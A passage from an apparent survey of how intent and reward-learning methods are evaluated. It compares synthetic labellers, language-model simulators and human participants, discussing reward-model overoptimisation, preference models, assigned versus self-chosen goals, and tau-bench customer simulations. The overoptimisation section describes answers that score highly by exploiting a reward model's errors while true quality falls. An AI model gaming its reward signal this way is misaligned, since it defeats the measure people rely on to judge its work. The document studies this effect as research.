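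Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulate a milder kind of error. They add noise to the rewards before the simulated person compares them, so most of the wrong answers concern clips of similar value. A moderate amount of this noise sometimes improved the trained policies. Human error looks much more harmful in the first study than in this one, though the two also differ in other ways. Which result applies to real people depends on which comparisons they tend to get wrong.

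In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) gave the simulated person faulty plans instead of faulty answers. Some of their gridworld agents looked only a short way ahead, and others overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go wrong. Two more discounted the future in a way that made them change their minds as a temptation got closer. The naive version doesn't anticipate this change, while the sophisticated version does and plans a route that avoids the temptation.

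Shah and colleagues used a neural network to learn both an agent's rewards and its way of planning, without specifying the agent's bias in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't separate the two, so the method also needed either some tasks with known rewards or an assumption that the agent was close to optimal. Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was only an approximate planner, which reduced accuracy by much more than learning the planner improved it.

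People's judgment of an event also depends on what came before it, while most methods just add up the reward of each moment. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) simulate labellers with a memory in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. In one of their five tasks, reaching a treasure earns nothing unless the agent has already collected a key. In another, the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. The method is given only the agent's path and a total score for it, so it has to learn that the key or the charging time matters. Policies trained on the inferred rewards matched or beat policies with direct access to the true ones. But Early and colleagues knew in advance that two numbers could hold everything the labeller needed to remember, and they gave their models a memory of exactly that size,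 whereas nobody knows the right size for a person.

Zhu and colleagues gave their method similar help in a test with changing goals. A simulated snake chases one reward at a time across a 48×48 grid, and each time it collects one, another appears elsewhere. The researchers supplied the method with the time of each change, but acknowledge that these times might be unknown in practice.

Preferences between clips are one of six kinds of evidence that Metz and colleagues generate from the same reward function. The others are ratings from 1 to 10, demonstrations, corrections of a flawed attempt, descriptions of how good a type of situation is, and comparisons between such descriptions. Across ten simulated environments, the two kinds based on descriptions generally produced the best policies, and descriptions were also robust to noise.

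A designer can't use this ranking to decide what to ask real people for, because the simulated person states the average reward of a whole cluster of situations as easily as she picks between two clips. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them, but a program does both equally consistently. Metz and colleagues note that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

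### A large model in place of people

Chatbot answers have no benchmark reward function comparable to a robot's speed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model, a language model with 6 billion parameters trained on human comparisons to score answers, and treated its scores as the truth. They had the gold model label pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

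They wanted to know what happens when a system pushes too hard on an imperfect estimate of what people want. The simplest way to push is to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the chatbot's ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score changed by roughly

d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Beyond that point the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls. To trace such a curve with human judges, the researchers would have had to pay for fresh judgements at every point along it.

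The curve shows how far a proxy's scores can diverge from those of the model that labelled its training data. That gold model imperfectly reproduces the judgments of human labellers, so an answer can get a high gold score by exploiting the model's errors, and it would still count as a success in the experiment. A language model's labels may also be easier for another language model to learn than a person's.

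*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) prompts existing chatbots to say which of two answers is better, instead of training a gold model, and checks these simulated annotators against paid workers. Because real annotators disagree with one another, it uses 13 different simulated ones and flips a quarter of the labels at random. Without this variation, the simulation did not reproduce the decline that sets in when a chatbot optimises too hard against a reward model trained on human labels. The full simulation ranked training methods in almost the same order as human data did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

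Few simulations have a check like this, and it makes AlpacaFarm good evidence about which training method will do better with paid workers' labels. But those workers judged answers to other people's requests, so the check doesn't cover what the requesters wanted.

### What an exact reference makes possible

With a programmed reward function, researchers can calculate regret exactly and as often as they like. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2013) varies the number of demonstrations from 10 to 10,000 on a 32×32 grid and measures the loss relative to the best achievable value, averaged over 10 runs. Researchers could hardly collect 10,000 demonstrations from people, even for a single run.

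An exact reference also lets researchers locate errors in the inferred reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), an agent delivers coffee to an office and earns 2 points for strong coffee and 1 for weak. The inferred function gets both values right but makes one mistake. When an agent carrying strong coffee runs into a decoration, the task should end, but the function treats the agent as if it were now carrying weak coffee. If the intent had been a human customer's, nobody could have told whether this was a mistake or an odd but genuine preference.

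Researchers can also check whether different scores for an inferred reward function agree. Metz and colleagues measured how well each inferred function correlated with the true one, then trained policies on the inferred function. On a simulated humanoid, the policies came close to expert performance even though the inferred rewards correlated poorly with the true ones. On the Ant task, the correlation was high but the policies fell short of expert performance.

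Because everything else stays fixed, researchers can introduce one error at a time and measure its effect. If a method does worse with the myopic teacher than with the oracle, the myopia caused the difference. Errors are harder to isolate with human labellers, who can be tired, distracted and confused at the same time. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues argue in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that every evaluation should include synthetic feedback because it allows cheap and fair comparisons, though they don't think it is sufficient on its own.

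### Errors that nobody programmed

These experiments include only imperfections that a researcher thought of and knew how to write down. Sometimes the method was built to handle the same imperfection, which makes the test a case of the inverse crime. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) assume that drivers differ in how many steps ahead they reason about each other, and they test their method on simulated drivers that differ in the same way. They acknowledge this, calling the method's advantage over rival methods mainly a "sanity check".

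Tian and colleagues then tested their method on recordings of real drivers merging in traffic. They didn't know these drivers' true reward functions, so they couldn't score the inferred rewards directly. Instead, they checked whether simulated drivers with the inferred rewards yielded when the real drivers had. Their method got 93% of these decisions right, compared with 73% and 60% for the two other methods. This is better evidence that the method suits real drivers than a test with programmed rewards. But it supports only the claim that the method predicts behaviour, and very different rewards can predict the same behaviour.

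Even for errors on the list, the researcher has to decide how strong to make them. Metz and colleagues describe their noise as a simple assumption and recommend fitting it to measurements of people. For some errors, few measurements were available. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how fatigue affects people who label behaviour for reinforcement learning, or whether distraction lowers the quality of their labels.

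Other errors are systematic. Suppose a contractor reads "move to the right" as the robot's right instead of the right of the screen. Her answers are consistent, and a good method will infer exactly the reward function she is using, which is the wrong one. Raising the mistake teacher's error rate from 10% to 20% would not prepare a method for this misunderstanding. A researcher could program it too, but only after finding out that people have it.

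## Studies in which people are given a goal

Researchers can find errors that nobody thought to program by replacing the synthetic labeller with people while keeping control of the goal. They tell participants what to want, such as a robot that walks well or a delivery van that earns as much money as possible, and let them choose or act for themselves. The participants' habits, slips and misreadings are real, so the study tests the model of human behaviour. The researcher usually also sets the standard for scoring. The results depend heavily on how precisely the researcher states the goal, since people fill in whatever the instructions leave out.

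### A crowd and a program train the same robot

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, once with labels from a crowd and once with labels from a program. In each of 10 rounds, they selected 200 pairs of clips and had 50 people compare every pair. The people read a description of the task, which for walking was the one Christiano and colleagues had used. They then picked the better example, called a tie or said they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label, and the researchers trained the reward model on 100 labelled pairs per round. The program always picked the clip that earned more of the benchmark's hand-written reward.

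Metcalf and colleagues scored each policy by dividing the hand-written reward it earned by what a policy trained directly on that reward earned at the same stage. A score of 1 means that learning from labels did as well as learning from the reward itself.

| Task | First round, human labels | First round, synthetic labels | After last round, human labels | After last round, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
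| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human labels gave better policies at the start and worse ones at the end. The policy used for comparison was also improving, so the drop in the walking score from 0.87 to 0.80 doesn't mean that the robot got worse.

The first round is the cleaner comparison because the crowd and the program judged the same clips. The robot was still moving more or less at random, and people often called a tie, which the program never did. If two clips show equally poor attempts at walking, one will still earn slightly more reward, and the program labels it as clearly better. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties explain why the human labels worked better.

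From the second round on, each robot produced its own clips, so the crowd and the program no longer labelled the same material. Policies trained on the two sets of labels scored about the same on average until the last round of labels, when those trained on the program's labels scored higher. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide a robot once every clip looks close to the target.

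Random slips are an unlikely cause, because a majority vote of 50 people removes most of them. People also agreed more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The crowd's labels were therefore most reliable when its robots began to fall behind. Selecting labels for high agreement didn't help much. When Metcalf and colleagues trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, the walking score was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs. Only the running score rose, from 1.01 to 1.08, which was within the normal variation between runs.

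Even the agreement between human and synthetic labels predicted the result poorly. In the first round, the crowd agreed with the program on 75% of the walking pairs and only 58% of the running pairs, but the two running policies had the closest scores.

All these scores came only from the hand-written reward, even for robots that had learned from people. When Metcalf and colleagues looked at the robot that the crowd had taught to walk, they saw it running, with both feet off the ground in one frame. It still scored 0.80, so the reward function for walking evidently gives running a high score. They couldn't easily tell whether the robot that had learned to run ever had both feet off the ground.

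The final gap therefore has two possible explanations. The crowd may have been bad at recognising when a robot was standing well, or it may have been judging by a slightly different goal, as the contractors who judged the Ant robot for Christiano and colleagues were. Asking new judges to compare the finished robots using the same written instructions would help to decide between the two.

### Teaching people the numbers

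Knox and colleagues left less room for such disagreement by teaching people the reward function. Their participants learned a game in which a van crosses a 10×10 grid. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, coins add $1, roadblocks subtract $1, reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep loses $50. The researchers told participants to maximise the van's financial outcome, had them practise driving it, and then had them compare 40 to 50 pairs of short clips.

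With a known reward function, Knox and colleagues could test which human model fits people's answers. They compared the two models from their example of the cars and the brick wall: the usual one, which sums each clip's rewards, and their own, which measures how far the driving falls short of the best possible:

shortfall = V(start) − (money earned in the clip + V(end))

V is the most money that the van can still earn from a position. Suppose the van is five moves from its destination on ordinary road. The first four moves cost $1 each and the last one earns $50, so V is $46. In one clip, the van drives three moves towards the destination, which costs $3 and leaves it where V is $49. The shortfall is 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0. In another clip, it drives three moves the wrong way, which also costs $3 but leaves it where V is $43, so the shortfall is $6. The usual model predicts that people will split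 evenly between the clips, because both cost $3. With b = 1 and one point per dollar, the shortfall model predicts that over 99% will prefer the first clip.

After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 answers from 50 people. Their measure of misfit, for which lower is better, was 0.57 for the shortfall model, 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for a coin toss. These scores correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so even the better model predicts individual answers weakly. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because participants could answer "same", and neither model can beat a coin toss on those answers. Knox and colleagues also deliberately made bad driving easy to spot and the best route hard to find, so people could not always judge the shortfall correctly.

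The choice of model mattered most when there was little data. When Knox and colleagues divided the answers into training sets of about 180 or more, both models led to near-optimal driving every time. With sets of 18 to 90 answers, the shortfall model did so more often than the usual model. The usual model had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had collected some of the clips solely to help it. Without those clips, it produced driving worse than random moves.

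The usual model would have another problem even if people followed it perfectly. Suppose every move earned $2 more. Two three-move clips would each gain $6, so the model would predict the same preferences as before. But an ordinary move would now earn $1, so the best plan would be to drive around forever and never deliver anything. A method that assumes the usual model can't determine which of the two reward functions people have in mind from their preferences between clips of equal length.

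These results apply to people who had accepted the researchers' goal. Knox and colleagues removed anyone who scored poorly on questions about the game, and anyone who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. Those exclusions make sense in a game with a fixed penalty for hitting sheep, but they also mean that a participant who followed a wish of her own would count as inattentive.

### What labellers think will happen next

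The shortfall model assumes that people value the end of a clip as if the van will drive perfectly from then on. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) instead assume that people value it according to what they expect the machine to do. This can reverse a labeller's choice between two clips even when her goal stays the same. Suppose one clip ends two moves from the destination but beside a sheep, and another ends six moves away on a clear road. With perfect driving, the positions are worth $49 and $45, so she prefers the first. If she thinks the van has a 10% chance of hitting the sheep, the first is worth 0.9 × 49 − 0.1 × 50 = $39.10, and she prefers the second.

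To test whether beliefs affect real answers, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the traffic laws and overtook safely. A second group saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, quickly in one clip and more cautiously in the other. After attention checks and some random removals to equalise the groups, each had 46 people.

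Participants who had watched the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than those who had watched the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person from each group at random, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. The group without a video didn't differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect may be different for answers given with less confidence.

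A method that ignores beliefs would infer that people who saw the crash care more about safety. Dandekar and colleagues think these people just expected worse driving, and participants' written comments suggest that the videos changed their opinions of the car. But the researchers only asked participants to help improve a self-driving car and gave them no reward function. Participants had to decide for themselves how much risk was worth taking to save time, and watching a crash could have changed that judgment too. The study draws more on people's own preferences than the delivery game does, but it has no reference intent that could separate a change in beliefs from a change in preferences.

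A labeller's wrong beliefs about a robot can make the resulting robot worse. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, a robot had to get past two cliff squares while moving at random half the time. It scored an average of −7.36 when the simulated labeller knew how often it moved at random, and −8.45 when she assumed it had perfect control. But when the robot moved at random only 10% of the time, it did better with a labeller who assumed perfect control than with one who knew the true rate.

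### Changing people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same kind of delivery game to test three ways of bringing people's answers closer to a chosen model of human behavior. Most researchers instead respond to a poor model by looking for a better one.

The first was to display each clip's total earnings, or its shortfall, next to the clip. People's answers moved significantly towards whichever figure they saw, even though nobody told them to use it. This shows that people can be influenced, but the method isn't practical because the software needs the true reward function to calculate the figures.

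The second intervention was training. Ten people learned to calculate total earnings and another ten learned to calculate the shortfall, with practice and feedback. Each group's answers then fitted the model it had been taught much better than untrained people's answers did. The reward functions learned from the shortfall group's answers led to near-optimal driving more often, but those learned from the total-earnings group's answers did comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the usual model, under which very different reward functions can fit the same answers. People's answers can therefore fit a model better while the inference from them gets worse.

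Training carried over only partly to an unfamiliar spaceship game with a different reward function. People who had learned to add up earnings kept doing so. Those who had learned to calculate the shortfall fitted that model no better than untrained people, and they reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people already fitted the shortfall model better than trained people fitted the earnings model. Even so, the reward functions learned in the new game improved for both models.

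The third method changed only the question. Each group of nine people saw one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about outcomes moved answers significantly towards total earnings, while asking about decisions had no significant effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, a question meant to encourage one model significantly moved answers towards a different one.

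Whether such changes solve the problem depends on whose goal the answers are meant to express. Paid labellers who apply a company's guidelines pursue an assigned goal in their real jobs too. Training them to apply it in a way the learning method can interpret is like training examiners to use a marking scheme. The spaceship game suggests that such training can also help with examples it did not cover.

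For someone with her own goal, the same training could hide the problem. Suppose a booking site asks the traveller, "Which flight is the better decision?" She may pick the cheap early flight because it sounds sensible, although she would have picked the later one if asked which she preferred. If most travellers do the same, their answers become more regular and the model fits them better, but we can't tell from the fit which question revealed what she wanted.

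Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods change how people express preferences without changing the underlying reward function. This is a reasonable assumption in their experiments, because they had just taught participants the reward function and tested them on it. It would be much harder to check if the traveller had her own goal. She also couldn't follow the training as the participants did, because she has no list showing how many dollars an hour of sleep is worth.

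### Learning from human demonstrations

People can also show a machine what to do. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which design choices matter when an agent learns from demonstrations. In the methods they studied, a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour apart from the agent's, and the agent gets reward for behaviour that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator.

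Let D be the probability that the classifier gives to "this came from the demonstrator". Researchers convert D into a reward in several ways, including these two:

- ln D − ln(1 − D)
- −ln(1 − D)

The first formula worked best with demonstrations from another program, provided that Orsini and colleagues also corrected for differences in episode length, but the second worked best with human demonstrations. Testing only on synthetic demonstrations would therefore have led a researcher to pick the wrong formula for people. In AlpacaFarm, by contrast, simulated annotators had produced almost the same ranking of training methods as human data, so a simulation that preserves rankings in one setting may not do so in another.

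The formulas differ most when the learner does something that the demonstrator never did. If D is 0.01, the first formula gives about −4.6 and the second about 0.01. As D approaches zero, the penalty under the first grows without limit, while the second never falls below zero. An unlimited penalty makes sense if the learner can copy the demonstrator exactly, but in these tasks it couldn't. The people stopped when they thought they had finished, while the learner always had to run for 200 steps, and some human demonstrations were longer than that. People may also pause to think. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the limited penalty helped because the learner couldn't avoid every difference.

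The human data covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, and Orsini and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from them. The scores also came from a programmed reward that didn't exactly match the demonstrators' goals. The door task gives the highest reward when the door is fully open, while a person may consider the job done slightly earlier. Some of the hammer demonstrations scored so low that they were probably failures. Orsini and colleagues still consider the programmed reward a reasonable measure, and it probably is for a nail or a door. But human and synthetic demonstrations may differ partly because their goals differed, as with the crowd that taught a robot to "walk".

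### Helpers and robots that must work out the goal

In the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues, the helper could not see the plan of the house. The 16 participants first built the house alone for practice. They then built it four more times, once alone, once with each of two trained assistants, and once with an expert human. The order varied so that practice would not favour one helper, and nobody told participants which helper they had.

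Including an expert human helper is useful because it indicates how much help a skilled person can give without seeing the plan, which is a fairer standard for an assistant than perfect knowledge of the goal. The helpers had to infer the goal, but the participants had no decisions to make about the house. They had a complete, fixed plan and had already built the house once. Someone designing her own house might decide where the windows go after seeing the walls, and a helper that finished the walls quickly could influence her choice. In the study, that influence could only show up as a departure from the plan.

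Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. A user may push the arm away from her laptop for a reason that the robot can't represent. In their method, she teaches the robot the missing idea by moving the arm from places where the idea applies strongly, such as directly above the laptop, to places where it doesn't. The robot then fits a function for the idea's value, on the assumption that this value falls along each movement.

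Bobu and colleagues had 12 people teach a robot three features in a simulator: distance from the table, closeness to the laptop, and closeness to a person. The researchers described each feature and displayed it in 3D, and each participant gave ten movements per feature. The functions the robot learned from participants were much closer to the researchers' own definitions than untrained functions were, and did not differ significantly in accuracy from functions the researchers taught. With so few participants, all from technical backgrounds, the study doesn't show that the two groups teach equally well.

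The study shows that people can communicate an idea to a robot once they have it clearly in mind. But the researchers chose the idea, including the distance of 30 centimetres beyond which closeness to the laptop stops mattering. A participant who wanted half a metre between her coffee and her laptop would still have had to teach 30 centimetres, and teaching her own preference would have lowered her accuracy. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they "only tested whether users could teach features we tell them about", and add that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

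### How people behave when the goal is their own

All these results would carry over easily to self-chosen goals if people pursued assigned goals in exactly the same way. Web search researchers have compared the two directly. For *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*, Russell and Grimes had 401 people search from their usual computers, mostly at home, in autumn 2005. One assigned task asked for the street address of the Stop N Shop grocery store nearest to a given postcode. For their own tasks, participants thought of something they were "genuinely interested in finding or learning about" and wrote down what they hoped to do with it.

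| Average per session | Own search | Assigned search |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 287 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Different queries | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Follow-up queries that reuse a word | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Uses of the back button | 3.08 | 1.5 |

People spent nearly twice as long on their own goals as on assigned tasks, but typed fewer queries. They kept going back to the same page of results and opening other links. Russell and Grimes think they were more engaged. The assigned tasks also supplied search terms and made it obvious when to stop, while people described their own goals loosely, as in "find a leather jacket".

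Some of the difference may come from the subject matter. The assigned searches in the analysis were for local information, products and images, while people could choose anything for their own. People's own searches took longer on average than each of the three assigned types, but the people looking for a leather jacket might have behaved much the same if a researcher had assigned them that search. The goals people chose weren't entirely natural either, because participants had to come up with them on request. Searches that people had already planned to make could differ even more from assigned ones.

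For intent inference, the change in behaviour matters more than the extra time. Suppose a helper learns from assigned searches that people who press the back button have usually opened a useless page. Someone browsing jackets would press it twice as often while comparing options, and the helper might wrongly infer that she disliked everything she opened. The helper is also easy to score on an assigned task with one correct address. "Find a leather jacket" has no single correct answer, and the searcher may decide what kind she wants only after seeing several.

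Researchers can make assigned goals more realistic by leaving more of the goal to the participant. *The IIR evaluation model* (Borlund, 2003) recommends giving participants a short cover story, called a simulated work task situation. In one example, the participant is about to graduate and look for a job in industry, and wants to know what employers will expect. Everyone gets the same story, so researchers can compare search systems, but each participant decides what they need to find out and whether a document helps. Participants also bring real information needs, which researchers use as a baseline for the invented ones.

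In Borlund (2000), *Experimental components for the evaluation of interactive information retrieval systems*, participants searched for both real and invented needs, and the results supported using invented needs in place of real ones. They also indicated that a story should suit the participants, because that motivates them. A graduate looking for work can take on the job story much more easily than the Stop N Shop task, which requires her to imagine living at someone else's postcode. That may explain why Borlund's results are more encouraging than those of Russell and Grimes. However, finding no difference between two kinds of search is weaker evidence than finding one, since a small study can easily miss a real difference.

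*A study of the use of simulated work task situations* reviewed 67 publications and found that researchers using the method often neglected the requirement to include participants' own needs and did too little to fit the stories to the participants. Without the real needs, researchers cannot check whether the invented ones produced realistic behaviour.

A study of flight booking could use the same pairing. Each participant would book two trips, one based on a story, such as a cousin's wedding in Denver on Saturday morning, and one that she was already planning. The researchers wouldn't have exact weights like those that Lin and colleagues assigned in FlightPref, because she would decide for herself how much an early start matters. But they could see whether she compares flights, changes her mind and answers questions in the same way on both trips. If she doesn't, a helper's success with the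 wedding trip is poor evidence that it would understand what she wants from her own trip.

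## Language models playing users with scripted goals

Studies with human participants are slow to repeat, so developers of chatbots and customer-service agents often give the written goal to a language model instead. The model plays the customer, so the developers can test a new version of their agent overnight. But the test is only as realistic as the model's imitation of a customer.

### One booking from start to finish

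*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task includes an instruction that only the model playing the customer can see. The agent gets a document with the company's rules, along with tools for searching and changing the company's database.

In one airline task, a customer called Mia Li wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20, in economy and not before 11:00. She prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop, and she wants the cheapest option if there are several. The instruction also covers her bags, insurance and payment. The model playing her must not volunteer anything, so the agent has to find all this out by asking.

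In the published run, the direct flights leave at 1:00 for $100 and at 6:00 for $121, and the simulated customer turns both down as too early. The agent then finds two connections in the evening, for $255 and $261. It books the cheaper one, using a $250 travel certificate and charging the remaining $5 to her card. A program compares the resulting database with the one the researchers prepared. The run gets full credit if the two are identical and the agent's messages contain any facts the task requires, such as the size of a refund, and none otherwise.

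The reference intent therefore exists in two forms, as the text the model acts out and as the database state the program checks. Yao and colleagues had to make sure the text led to that state and no other. They ran each draft with an agent, read the conversation and rewrote the instruction until they were certain it was unambiguous. If a draft didn't mention a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might pick a different card each time, so the instruction had to specify the card. They still traced 4 of the 40 failed runs they examined to typos or ambiguities in the instructions.

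This editing makes the scoring easy and objective. It also removes everything the customer might not have decided yet. A real traveller who had ruled out mornings might reconsider if she learned that the 6:00 flight would save her $134. The script doesn't allow for that, so an agent that sold her the cheaper flight would fail.

An agent can understand the customer and still fail a τ-bench run, because success also depends on how well it does arithmetic, follows rules and searches a database. Of the 36 failures that Yao and colleagues blamed on the agent, about a quarter were wrong decisions about the shop's rules, and about a fifth left part of a request undone.

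### Giving the same scripts to people

Zhou and colleagues had people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. They recruited 451 people in the United States and collected three conversations per task. The participants talked to the same agent, based on GPT-5.2, as 31 simulators did. Afterwards they answered a survey about whether the agent had completed the task and how the conversation had gone.

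To compare simulators with people, Zhou and colleagues average six scores, each from 0 to 100. Four of them cover the customer's behaviour: style, the amount of information per message, clarification, and reactions to errors. The other two cover how often the agent succeeds and how the customer rates it. For a single behaviour, with a share m of the simulator's messages and h of people's, the score is

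100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages as a customer contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0. Zhou and colleagues also compared groups of participants with one another, and those comparisons averaged 92.7, a fairer target than 100 because no two groups behave identically. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike.

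The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It passed more often with most general-purpose models than with people. It passed less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the script, since these models also didn't behave much like people.

The participants often disagreed with the database check. They judged 70.6% of the runs that failed it successful, and 33% of the runs that passed it unsuccessful or only partly successful. They rated the conversation almost the same whether the run had passed or failed.

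It isn't clear whether to trust the participant's verdict or the check's. A participant sees the agent's messages but not the database, so she may be happy with a booking that charged the wrong card. The check fails every outcome except the prepared one, including outcomes the customer would have accepted. It can also pass a run in which the agent correctly refuses a request, which the customer may not count as success. Zhou and colleagues add that other researchers have found errors in some of the tasks.

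The participants were role-playing, so they judged whether the agent had met a goal they had just read on the screen, and a wrong booking would not have affected them. Their verdicts are evidence of how the conversation looked from the customer's side, but not of whether the agent understood what the participants themselves wanted.

### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

Zhou and colleagues print two conversations about returning an air purifier, one with a human customer and one with GPT-4o playing the customer. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. GPT-4o needed three turns, compared with eight for the person.

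| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contains a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Proposes a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

An agent that receives all the details at once has little left to infer. It doesn't have to choose the next question or work out what a three-word answer refers to. Simulated customers also help it recover from mistakes. When an agent brought up the wrong reservation, one person playing the customer typed only "Wrong reservation", twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and offered the agent something else to do. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode".

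Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a human user on 50 tasks by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rate also matched its rate with people less closely. The test covered only one prompt and one model, so a better prompt may exist.

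The gap between simulators and real customers is probably larger than these figures suggest. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to screen the human conversations and reject participants who played their part badly or invented facts, so people who strayed from the script are under-represented. The remaining participants were still pursuing an assigned goal, and the web-search comparison by Russell and Grimes suggests that people behave differently when the goal is their own.

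### Which people a simulator resembles

A single simulated customer stands in for everyone who might use the agent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) checked how well it represents different groups. They ran 18 of the retail tasks with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. Most groups had about 40 participants.

They first ran each task five times with a simulated customer and sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent passed. The gap in the table is the average difference between the human and simulated success rates across these levels, in percentage points.

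| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success rate | Gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The agent's success rate did not differ by a statistically significant amount between countries, but it did between the two American groups. Across all ages, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks successfully for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age range. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They can't attribute it to dialect alone,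 because all the speakers of the standard dialect were White and all the others were Black. A developer who tested only with the simulated customer would get a single success rate, which would not reveal the disparity.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the overall success rate. On these 18 tasks, the agent's overall rates were close, at 50% with the simulated customer and 45.2% with American participants. But on the tasks it never passed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of these participants, and on those it passed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The average gap for Americans was 15.1 points.

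Part of that gap is probably due to chance. An agent with a 20% chance of passing a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. The agent therefore failed some of the "impossible" tasks only by chance, and would also have passed a few of them in a fresh set of simulated runs. Comparing the results from people with a second set of simulated runs would have shown how much of the gap was not due to chance.

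An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model plays the user. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did, so a company could report a nine-point improvement by changing only the simulator.

Seshadri and colleagues also gave the simulated customer an identity, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. This reduced the gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but using Kenyan names and Nairobi increased the gap for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. Limiting polite phrases had similarly mixed effects.

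They then read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who had caused each failure.

| Who caused the failure | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Seshadri and colleagues attribute the higher rate of human error to the ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance that people bring to a conversation. A customer makes an error here when she departs from the script, for example by dropping the second of two requests. Someone returning her own desk lamp has no script, so she can't make quite the same error. If she drops a request, she may have forgotten it or decided it isn't worth another five minutes. A good agent would try to find out which, but τ-bench would fail the run either way.

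### When no script settles the choice

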